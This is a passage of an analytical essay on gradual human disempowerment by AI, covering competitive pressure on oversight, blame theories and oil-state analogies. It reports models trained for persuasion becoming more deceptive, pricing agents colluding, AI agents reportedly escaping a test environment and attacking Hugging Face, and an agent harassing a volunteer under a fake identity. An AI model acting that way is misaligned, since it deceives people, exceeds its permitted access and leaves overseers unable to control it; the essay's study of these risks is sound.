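David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, described this pressure with a simple model during the LessWrong discussion with Greenblatt. Two groups of people, each with its own AI, compete for power. Humans start in charge of both groups and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing, on condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. The group with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that group A would survive but its humans would no longer be in power.

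Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive, and whether B would keep losing ground or lose some once and then keep pace. An example with invented numbers shows how much that difference matters. Two groups start out equal and would each grow by 30% a year. In one version, oversight lowers group B's growth to 27% a year. In the other, B loses 30% of its resources at the start, perhaps because it stops to make its AI safe, and then grows as fast as A.

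| Year | B's share if oversight costs 3 points every year | B's share after a single loss of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 44% | 41% |
| 30 | 33% | 41% |
| 100 | 9% | 41% |

For about the first 15 years, the yearly cost does less damage than the single loss. After that it does more, and B's share keeps falling towards zero. Group B still gets richer, with about 1,300 times its starting wealth after 30 years, but it has less and less say in the world it shares with A. The fall in B's share might stop early, because growth would probably slow long before a century had passed. At 30% a year, an economy would become about 250 billion times larger in that time.

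Krueger's survival rule makes his model much harsher than this. After one week, a group growing at 27% a year is less than 0.05% smaller than a group growing at 30%. Under his rule, that gap destroys the slower group. Real competitors can usually survive being slightly smaller, although a country facing a hostile neighbour may have less room than a company with loyal customers.

Greenblatt's own version has two AI companies and no government intervention. Company A wants only for AI systems descended from its own to hold power, while company B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. B's position in the race is random, anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can copy A's strategy on behalf of B's people, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

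Greenblatt supposed that, if alignment isn't solved, B might delay for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B would then need a lead of more than a month, which it has in two cases out of six, so its overall chance falls to one in six. This is a large disadvantage, but B faces it only once. Greenblatt added that if B failed in this way, the problem would be misaligned AI and not the gradual process the paper describes. He thought he and Krueger disagreed mainly about whether keeping AI aligned would be a permanent disadvantage.

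### What would make the cost recur

One reason to expect a recurring cost is that people can't responsibly trust even a perfectly aligned AI without evidence that it is aligned. Krueger expects good evidence to be extremely expensive. A company that tested each new system thoroughly would pay again with every generation, while a rival that tested its systems only briefly would save money and time.

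He also imagined an obedient AI offering to build a successor that would let its owners win, but with only a 90% chance that the successor would be aligned. He thinks people would accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%. The AI advises its owners honestly and they know the odds, but that doesn't protect them. They could refuse each offer, but they would then fall behind anyone who accepted.

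The slowness of human decisions may be another recurring disadvantage. Krueger thinks that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, it will be "organizational suicide" to wait hours or weeks for people to make a thoughtful decision. As AI gets faster, the same human meeting delays more work. This is a strong argument against having people approve every business decision, but a weaker one against Greenblatt's position, which only requires owners to decide how to spend the profits. They could do that once a year.

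If aligned AI could do the checking, owners would have to choose between safety and speed only temporarily. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson imagines millions of AI researchers working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If they start out aligned enough to make some progress, each improvement helps with the next. But he also considers that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complicated. Even millions of researchers might then never finish, and owners would keep facing that choice.

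A recurring cost also has to be large to matter. Greenblatt put the present cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of the world's output. If group B spent 1% of its output on this every year and invested the rest, it would grow by 29.7% instead of 30%, and after a century it would still have about 44% of the total. The actual loss would be smaller, because food would take a shrinking share of a growing economy. Another participant objected that people would want more than food, and that living as comfortably as today would take closer to all of present output. That share would also shrink with growth, but it could be a serious burden in the early years.

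The strong form of B is most believable where oversight sets a group back only slightly or only once. People who give up control in those conditions could have kept it and remained influential. Where oversight keeps setting a group back by a large amount, a group that refuses to give up control only delays its own decline unless its rivals refuse too.

### Whether the rivals could agree

Game theorists call the basic problem the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep full oversight of their AI. If both keep it, each gains 3. If both drop it, each gains 1, since both have taken the risk and neither has moved ahead. If only one drops it, that company gains 5 and the other gets nothing. If they choose only once, each company does better by dropping oversight, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 1, although they could each have had 3 by keeping it.

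Repeated play can change the answer, because each company can threaten to drop oversight for good if the other ever does. A company that drops oversight first then gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if each round has at least a one-half chance of being followed by another. But it is also stable for both companies to drop oversight in every round. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory of repeated games shows which outcomes rivals can sustain but does not predict which they will reach.

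Davidson expects the few leaders of the AI race to be able to coordinate, partly because governments can regulate companies and partly because the leaders are very likely in a repeated game. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could resist competition. But the repeated-game argument assumes there will be later rounds. If one country could gain a permanent military lead by breaking an agreement once, its rivals would have no chance to punish it, and they would know this before they signed.

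Duvenaud accepted that an AI truly aligned with one person might find that person a way out of such a trap. He thought the outcome depended on how hard it would be for people to coordinate. They might be fine if it is easy, but if it is hard they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

One obstacle to agreement is that the parties have to divide the gains. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a co-author of the paper pointed out that there is usually no clearly correct way to do this. For example, suppose two countries would both be safer if they slowed down. The country that is six months ahead wants a treaty that preserves its lead, and the other wants time to catch up. Even if honest advisers told both leaders that either treaty is better than none, each leader might still hold out for the one that favors their own country.

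Another obstacle is verification, which Davidson raised when he tried to write the strongest case against his own view. To trust a promise made by another country's AI, an inspecting AI would have to examine all of its training data and code. The other country might refuse, because the inspector could pass its secrets to a rival, and it has no reason to trust the inspector until somebody has inspected that system too. Davidson calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. He adds that some leaders refuse mutually beneficial deals because they think the other side has done terrible things, citing Israel and Palestine as an example.

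The number of people who have to cooperate also matters. The participant who had cited Chávez against Greenblatt pointed out that if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half thought this was stupid, the race would continue. Only some people have to take good advice for some humans to keep power, but nearly everyone who could win the race has to take it for a treaty to stop the race.

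Leaders may also understand the danger and accept it. The same co-author imagined one who settles for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the leader's AI takes over and does as it pleases. If enough people made that bargain, others would have to gain power quickly too, or they would have none left by the time their patience was supposed to benefit them. Davidson replied that this story involves misaligned AI, because otherwise the leader could hand over to a system that represented the leader's interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that people can simply face a choice between what they want now and what they want later. But a leader has a reason to accept the bargain only if a loyal AI is less competitive than a disloyal one, so this argument also depends on how much of a disadvantage oversight creates.

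Davidson considered a similar trade in which each group raises its relative status by 5% for 20 years and adds 1% to the later risk of catastrophe. If 20 groups made this trade, their gains in relative status would cancel out, and the risk would be about 18%, assuming each group's contribution was independent. Davidson expects most people to refuse such a trade, because they will have very long lives to lose and will become more cautious once they are comfortable. That may be true of the public, but the leaders most willing to gamble could be the ones who decide.

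These obstacles make it doubtful that leaders would agree in time, but they don't prove that agreement is impossible. Davidson expects fewer people to hold power by then, which would make agreement easier. If he is right, total disempowerment may be easiest to prevent after a great deal of power has already been concentrated.

### Deception that nobody asked for

Experiments can test whether competition produces harm that nobody intended, though they can't yet show an economy escaping human control. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

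A model wrote competing messages about the same item, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's favourite. A second method, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, and used a separate AI to check the results for false or harmful content.

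The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that was no more persuasive than before training would win 50% of its contests against the untrained version.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
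| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In another, it changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts.

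El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. These increases are large partly because the starting rates were low, and more than 95% of those posts still passed the check. Deception and success also did not always increase together. Llama's social media posts won more attention while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better. When human participants compared pairs of Llama's pitches, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real people, but it does not show that the false claims were the reason.

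The experiment is good evidence that rewarding a model only for winning can make it more dishonest, even when it is told to be honest. A company could do this without wanting to deceive anyone. But El and Zou chose what to reward and could have penalised false claims during training, and nobody in the experiment lost the ability to stop. They also didn't test whether a company that penalised false claims would lose its market, as the argument about competition requires.

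### High prices without a conspiracy

Economists have studied unintended harm from pricing software for longer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and increasingly chose those that had brought the most profit. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and had no instructions to cooperate.

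Calvano and his co-authors ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one firm cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The punishment matters because high prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly. The effect weakened with more firms but was still substantial with three or four. But the programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, so it is less clear what they would do in a real market.

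Evidence from real markets comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In a 2021 draft, they reported that adoption raised profit margins only at stations that had competitors. In a 2020 working paper, they had found that in markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since a station without rivals would also have gained if the software merely predicted demand better. The data don't show what the owners intended, and some may have hoped for this result.

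Language models don't need the long training to reach prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, yet the agents quickly reached such prices. The instructions stressed profit a second time in half of the 42 runs and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more in the other half. Prices were substantially higher with the first wording, although a manager could easily have chosen either without thinking about competitors.

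Fish and colleagues also found part of the reason. When they restarted earlier runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. The latest version of their paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes related behaviour, in which agents divided a market with several products between them.

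But high prices are not inevitable. Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they competed with one another. Those that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

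These studies show that a group of sellers can harm their customers even when none of them planned to and no machine was told to. This undermines B if it means that such harm always comes from someone wanting to take advantage of others. But the studies don't show that the sellers had no choice. In the German markets with two stations, margins stayed the same when only one adopted the software. If the software caused the increase, either owner could have prevented it by refusing, so the process was not agent-agnostic. In the language-model experiments, the outcome depended on things a person decides, either a few words of instruction or how often the agent revised its plan.

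The pricing studies are even weaker evidence about disempowerment. Customers paid more, but the software's owners collected the extra profit and could have switched it off. If anything, this is a small example of gains going to the machines' owners. The high prices also come from rivals competing less fiercely than they could, whereas in Krueger's model companies compete until they have nothing to spare. A company that earns more than the competitive margin has money it could spend on oversight.

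The studies even give Davidson some support, because they show rivals sustaining cooperation without a treaty or any direct communication. But a price is a single public number that a competitor can check within minutes, and it is much harder to see whether a rival has kept humans in charge of its AI.

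## Who is to blame when nobody intended the outcome

A petrol station owner who installs pricing software may not know that it will keep prices high all over town, but drivers can still ask whether the owner should have known. Claim C, that the people whose choices drive gradual disempowerment deserve blame for it, raises the same question on a much larger scale. Competitive pressure may explain those choices, but it doesn't necessarily excuse them.

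At least four things can make a person culpable for a harm:

- The person intended it.
- The person foresaw it and went ahead anyway.
- The person negligently failed to foresee it, although a reasonably careful person in the same position would have done so.
- The person could have stopped it and didn't.

Negligence is the most disputed ground for blame. In *What Does It Say About Me?*, Greenberg lists several legal theorists who doubt that it is culpable, mostly where criminal punishment is at stake. One reason for doubt is that someone who never thought of a risk did not choose to run it. Blaming people for failing to stop a harm is less controversial. In *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, Clarke (2011) thinks that if people are responsible for anything, they are surely responsible for some of the things they fail to do. But this ground applies only to people who had the power to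 act.

### A hundred agencies

An invented case shows how some of these grounds can hold without others. A government has 100 agencies, and each eventually hands one kind of decision to AI, such as who gets a visa or which restaurants to inspect. The AI does what the agencies want. In an emergency, the staff of an agency that still makes its own decisions could take over from the AI at one other agency. People can therefore switch off all the AI as long as no more than 50 agencies have automated. When the 51st automates, too few trained staff remain for the government to manage without AI. The other 49 agencies then automate too. If any one agency had refused, another would have become the 51st a little later, so no single refusal would have prevented the government from becoming dependent on AI.

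Nobody in this story intends the loss of control, and nobody foresees it, because each agency knows only about its own staff. The agency heads may have been negligent if a careful official would have asked what the other agencies were doing. The prime minister's office receives all 100 plans, so it has less excuse for not adding them up. It is also the body most able to stop the process.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Two usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether the official had acted willingly, and then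 to examine the excuses officials offer on each point. An agency head could dispute having caused the outcome by saying "It would have happened without me", or dispute having acted willingly by saying "I didn't know" or "I had no choice".

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) proposed naming overseers in advance who would answer for how an organisation is set up. An official assigned to count how many agencies could still manage without AI would then be an obvious person to blame if nobody did the count, even though that official had automated nothing.

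### Causing a harm without making the difference

"It would have happened without me" is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because a person can help cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, describe three people who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do. No single rescuer was needed, yet it would be odd to conclude that none of them helped. Braham and van Hees count an act as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that guarantees the result but would not guarantee it without that act. Each rescuer's act passes this test because any two rescuers could lift the trunk together, but none could lift it alone.

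The first 51 agencies pass it too. Together they guaranteed the loss of control, and any 50 of them would not have, so the 51st is no more a cause than the first. The last 49 did not cause the loss, because it had already happened when they acted, but they may have been just as careless as the others.

Braham and van Hees hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it, chose freely, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. To judge the opportunity, they count the realistic combinations of other people's choices in which the person's own act would not be a cause of the harm. They call this number the act's avoidance potential. Suppose all the agencies decide at once and everyone is sure to automate. There is then only one realistic combination to consider. Automating has an avoidance potential of 0 and refusing has 1, so an agency that could reasonably have refused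 is responsible, even though its refusal would not have changed the outcome.

Braham and van Hees apply the same reasoning to herders who ruin a shared pasture by each keeping too many cattle. A herder whose cattle contributed is responsible if he could reasonably have kept fewer. They would not expect him to keep every cow off the pasture if his family would starve. Similarly, an agency that automated to process visas a little faster could reasonably have refused, but an agency that could not otherwise have paid disabled people on time has a good excuse. How much an organization gives up to maintain oversight therefore affects whether it deserves blame as well as whether it survives competition.

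This argument is limited because Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows what each combination of choices would lead to. The agencies don't know this until somebody tells them, so before then, blaming them depends on whether they should have found out.

### Outcomes that nobody answers for

Braham and van Hees later examined responsibility voids, or outcomes for which no individual is responsible, in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They give the example of two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

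Similarly, suppose each agency has to buy one of two equally good but incompatible emergency systems without knowing what the others will buy. If they end up with different systems, none of them chose badly. But this void depends on where the story starts, because the friends could have discussed the meeting place beforehand and the agencies could have phoned one another. Braham and van Hees make the related point that a committee member who voted against a bad decision may still be partly responsible for it if the vote would not have taken place without that member agreeing to join.

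They also prove a result about institutions. They define a dictator as a person who can force any outcome, whatever everyone else does. Without a dictator, a decision procedure can guarantee that each feature of every outcome has someone responsible for it only if different people are sometimes responsible for different features. On a hiring committee, one member might be responsible for the appointment of a man and another for the choice of specialism. In government, one agency might answer for unfair visa decisions and another for unsafe restaurants. A public that wanted the same people to answer for everything, with no gaps, would have to accept a dictator, and so the concentration of power that critics fear.

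People can also be to blame for a harm, but too little to account for all of it. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example. Individuals were responsible for the crash, but their combined responsibility may seem too small for all the damage. The same could be true of 51 officials who each neglected to make a phone call and together caused a country to lose its self-government.

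### Blaming the group

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. He imagines three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They will buy it only if a majority agrees on each of three points: that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the pay cut is bearable. Each worker rejects a different point, so all three points pass by two votes to one, and the workers buy a device that each of them opposes. Pettit thinks spouses who suffer from the pay cut can blame only the group.

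Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have voted no on every point. The workers' responsibility depends on whether it is reasonable to expect people to vote against their honest opinion on a question of fact to get the right result. Pettit doesn't settle this, so his example doesn't prove that no individual is to blame.

In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List set out when a group is fit to be held responsible. The group must face a choice between good and bad options, be able to understand and judge them, and have enough control to choose between them. One government with 100 agencies can meet these conditions if its cabinet sees all the plans and can halt them, but a hundred competing companies can't meet them as a group because nobody decides for all of them. List and Pettit's argument for group blame is therefore strongest when a single institution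 loses control of itself, and much weaker when institutions are racing each other. Officials who designed the government badly could also deserve individual blame.

Holding a group liable is different from showing that someone in it did wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's classification, which treats group liability without fault as a separate category. A government could compensate people for a failed automation programme on this basis even if claim C were false.

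### Young's alternative to blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits was often the wrong response to this kind of harm. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines a single mother, Sandy, who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The landlords and letting agents she meets obey the law and mostly treat her decently. But she can't afford the deposit on a flat within reach of her work, and she and her two children may become homeless. Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people pursue ordinary aims within accepted rules and together leave others exposed to deprivation or domination.

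Young contrasts her account of responsibility with a liability approach, which assigns blame for a past harm to the people who did wrong. On her account, everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going shares a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing it. People with more power over the process, or more to gain from it, should usually do more. Young thinks those who do nothing deserve criticism but are not guilty. She would therefore reject C for most participants in gradual disempowerment, though she would still ask a lot of them.

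In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this distinction can't last. If someone has a responsibility to act this year and doesn't, then by next year they have failed in a duty, and it seems fair to blame them.

A public warning makes this objection harder to avoid. Suppose the national auditor announces how many staffed agencies the country needs to be able to switch off its AI.

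| Account | Who is to blame without a warning | Who is to blame after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Officials who contributed willingly, unless their ignorance was excusable | The same officials, who can no longer plead ignorance but may still have had no real choice |
| Braham and van Hees | Agencies that helped cause the loss, if they should have known and could reasonably have refused | Agencies that helped cause the loss and could reasonably have refused |
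| List and Pettit | The government, if it had the means to judge the danger | The government, if it could have halted the programme |
| Young | Nobody is guilty, but everyone involved should help to restore control | Still nobody, though those who do nothing deserve stronger criticism |

If the auditor's warning comes after 30 agencies have automated, those 30 acted in ignorance. But they could bring back their staff, so after the warning they may be to blame for not stopping a process they helped start. The next 21 agencies know what they are contributing to. An agency head who expects control to be lost, and accepts that in exchange for a faster service, is close to misusing her power, even though the warning changed only her knowledge and not her aims or incentives.

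She can't always know in advance that her decision will make no difference. If all 100 agencies had to decide at once and she thought each of the others was as likely as not to automate, there would be about an 8% chance that exactly 50 of the others would automate and her choice would decide the outcome. If she expected 90% of them to automate, that chance would be practically zero. The excuse that her decision makes no difference is best when she is sure that nearly everyone else will ignore the warning.

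### Sorting AI harms by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as a unified group and whether they acted deliberately. The last column below adds the ground for blame that fits each type best.

| Type | What happens | Closest ground of blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Many people create the technology, and no one is uniquely accountable | None specified |
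| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators didn't expect a major impact | Negligence, if they should have |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major benefit and caused harm by mistake | Negligence, if they should have known better |
| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence | Foresight |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals use AI to cause harm | Intention |
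| 6. State weaponisation | A state uses AI to cause harm | Intention |

Their real example of the first type is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. They also tell a story in which employers who only want reliable employees use a free program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same program, which directs them towards the unemployed, and the resulting arrests make its predictions look right.

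Critch and Russell also place the production web in the first type. They first ask whether a unified group is accountable for *creating* the technology, so a harm with no such group behind it can belong to this type even when many people are to blame for it. If the 100 agencies each built their own AI, the case belongs to the first type regardless of what anyone expected. If one company sold the same system to all 100, the case belongs to one of the later types, depending on what the company foresaw, even though the agencies made the same decisions. After the auditor's warning, every agency might be wilfully indifferent, but the case would still belong to the first type if they had built their systems separately.

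### California's suit against OpenAI

Far fewer people were involved when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them in July 2026. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or oversight. The complaint doesn't allege that any person wanted the attack.

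The complaint combines several grounds of blame. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate protection, and so foresaw the danger. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. Missing the signs may be negligence, which is a different fault from seeing them and carrying on. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI could hardly have stopped an attack it didn't know about, and the state blames it for not watching closely enough to know. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, it would have been hard to call further incidents unforeseeable.

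According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the reports it had published since July. An agency head could likewise point to the other 99 agencies. On Braham and van Hees's account, similar conduct by others doesn't excuse the company if it could reasonably have taken more care. But it might be a reason to regulate the whole industry rather than one company, which is closer to Young's view.

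California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But he sued two OpenAI organisations and no individuals, although the complaint leaves room to add defendants later. In a separate suit in June 2026, Florida's attorney general sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the state called reckless and wilful conduct. The two states thus disagree in practice about whether to blame a group or the person who leads it.

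Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California is suing under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to end the danger. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every customer the company allegedly misled. The orders may matter more than the penalties, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

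These are still allegations, but the case shows that people can allege serious fault without alleging a plot. It is an imperfect model of gradual disempowerment because the state had an obvious defendant. One company, OpenAI, trained the agents, ran the tests and could have stopped them. If OpenAI had been one of 51 companies whose agents caused harm only in combination, the state would have found it much harder to decide whom to sue.

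Sometimes there is nobody to sue. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) identifies 20 conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for AI, based on a review of 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. It finds 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

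Nguyen and colleagues argue that no amount of effort can produce accountability while such an arrangement lasts, though they accept that people can change it, for example by requiring operators to register. They also point out that some organisations benefit from a lack of accountability and maintain it. If a minister spread automation across 100 agencies so that nobody would have to answer for it, the minister would be the culprit. Accountability also differs from culpability, since an operator nobody can find may still deserve blame.

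### Whether prevention needs a culprit

People can prevent a harm without agreeing on who is to blame. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which can damage mental health even when the amount in any one meal is too small to notice. Regulators limit it without having to show that any grocer intends harm. Similarly, a law that let no more than 50 agencies automate would keep the country able to switch off its AI, whether the head of the 51st agency was plotting to take power or was just overworked.

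The diagnosis still affects which measures people choose. To stop people from plotting to seize power, *Extreme power concentration* recommends protecting whistleblowers, checking AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to follow the law, and testing whether their written instructions would let them help with a power grab. None of these measures would have protected the 100 agencies. Their AI had no secret loyalties, and there was no conspiracy for a whistleblower to expose. The AI also received no illegal orders, and even a system that refused every illegitimate order would have accepted all 100 requests to automate.

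Other measures change the incentives. A tax on AI could make replacing people less profitable, and the revenue could pay for human staff. The law could reserve some decisions for people, such as criminal verdicts or the use of lethal force. The summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for work to protect human influence and to estimate how much of it people have already lost. But Kulveit and his co-authors emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

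Human influence is hard to estimate. If officials approve whatever the AI proposes, the share of decisions with a human signature could stay at 100% while humans lose real control. A better test would be to switch off the AI at a few agencies for a week and see whether the staff could cope.

These measures could fail badly if the real danger is someone plotting to seize power. Someone who controlled the army's AI could stop paying the tax and give the reserved jobs to loyal supporters. A secret loyalty might not affect any measure of human influence until the day of the coup. Greenblatt said that the remedies in the 2025 paper mostly wouldn't help against the threats he finds plausible. He is right about most of them, since a tax on automation doesn't make AI honest or stop anyone building a bioweapon.

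Reserving some military and government jobs for humans is a partial exception. Human soldiers and officials can refuse to join a coup, and the state still needs citizens to fill these jobs. But a country that reserves them may become less competitive, and the safeguard works only if people can refuse an order without immediately losing their jobs.

Blame can change incentives. A company that expects to pay for foreseeable harm has a financial reason to keep up its oversight, even if its directors care only about profit. So someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is purely structural could still want courts to punish negligence. Braham and van Hees describe moral responsibility as a "weak" incentive, and they warn that measures which blame people who aren't responsible are unjust and use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

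Liability also has to take effect early. After total disempowerment, no human court would have enough real control to collect a penalty, so the threat of a lawsuit can deter companies only while the harms are still small enough for a court to deal with.

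## What history and present data show about who takes power from whom

No country has yet gone through gradual disempowerment, so the evidence comes from cases that resemble parts of it. If an identifiable group usually gained power in these cases, and usually acted in order to gain it, critics have good reason to suspect that AI will follow the same pattern.

### Oil states

Kulveit and his co-authors mainly compare a government that doesn't need its citizens to a state funded by oil. The ruler of such a state can pay for an army and a civil service while employing few people in the oil fields and taxing almost nobody.

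In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule. This was true outside the Middle East too. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not. That contrast fits the argument about AI, because a plantation needs many more workers than an oil well that earns the same money.

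Ross also tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money may keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They may also spend more on internal security. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes that usually lead to democracy. Only the first two explanations involve rulers doing something to stay in power, so the third is the closest to a process that no one is to blame for.

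Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Comparing countries can mislead, because a country with oil might have been authoritarian for other reasons before anyone drilled. So they collected much longer historical records and tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and many of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

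In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the long records combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profit. Governments in many countries then nationalised the industry, and prices rose steeply. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made a transition to democracy less likely only after this change. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the wider research, Ross concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

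The effect also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that this is because a state with oil can pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from letting the poor vote. A government made rich enough by AI might ease wealthy people's fears in the same way.

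Oil states usually have an identifiable group that gained, such as a royal family, a ruling party or a circle of officers. These people gained by deliberately taking the revenue from foreign companies and spending some of it on patronage and police. This evidence favours the objection on both questions.

But it doesn't follow that the rulers' characters explain the outcome. In Libya, King Idris ruled when the oil money began to flow in the 1960s. Muammar Gaddafi overthrew him in 1969 and governed for four decades without competitive elections. The two men wanted very different things, but ordinary Libyans had little say under either. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil money seems to free whoever controls the state from having to bargain with citizens, but its effect depends heavily on whether citizens can already remove that person. A rule about who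 may spend the revenue can change much more than replacing the ruler does.

Oil states are much weaker evidence for total disempowerment, in which rulers would lose control too, because the citizens of oil states lost influence to other people. The comparison may also understate what AI could do to ordinary people, because even Gaddafi needed human soldiers. In 2011 some of them joined a revolt, and the rebels overthrew him with help from foreign air forces.

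### Whether states needed their people or feared them

Evidence from oil-rich states covers only people who never had much power over their government. When the vote spread, by contrast, ordinary people gained power and elites gave some up. Duvenaud told Wiblin that states treated their people well because they needed them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued instead that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution.

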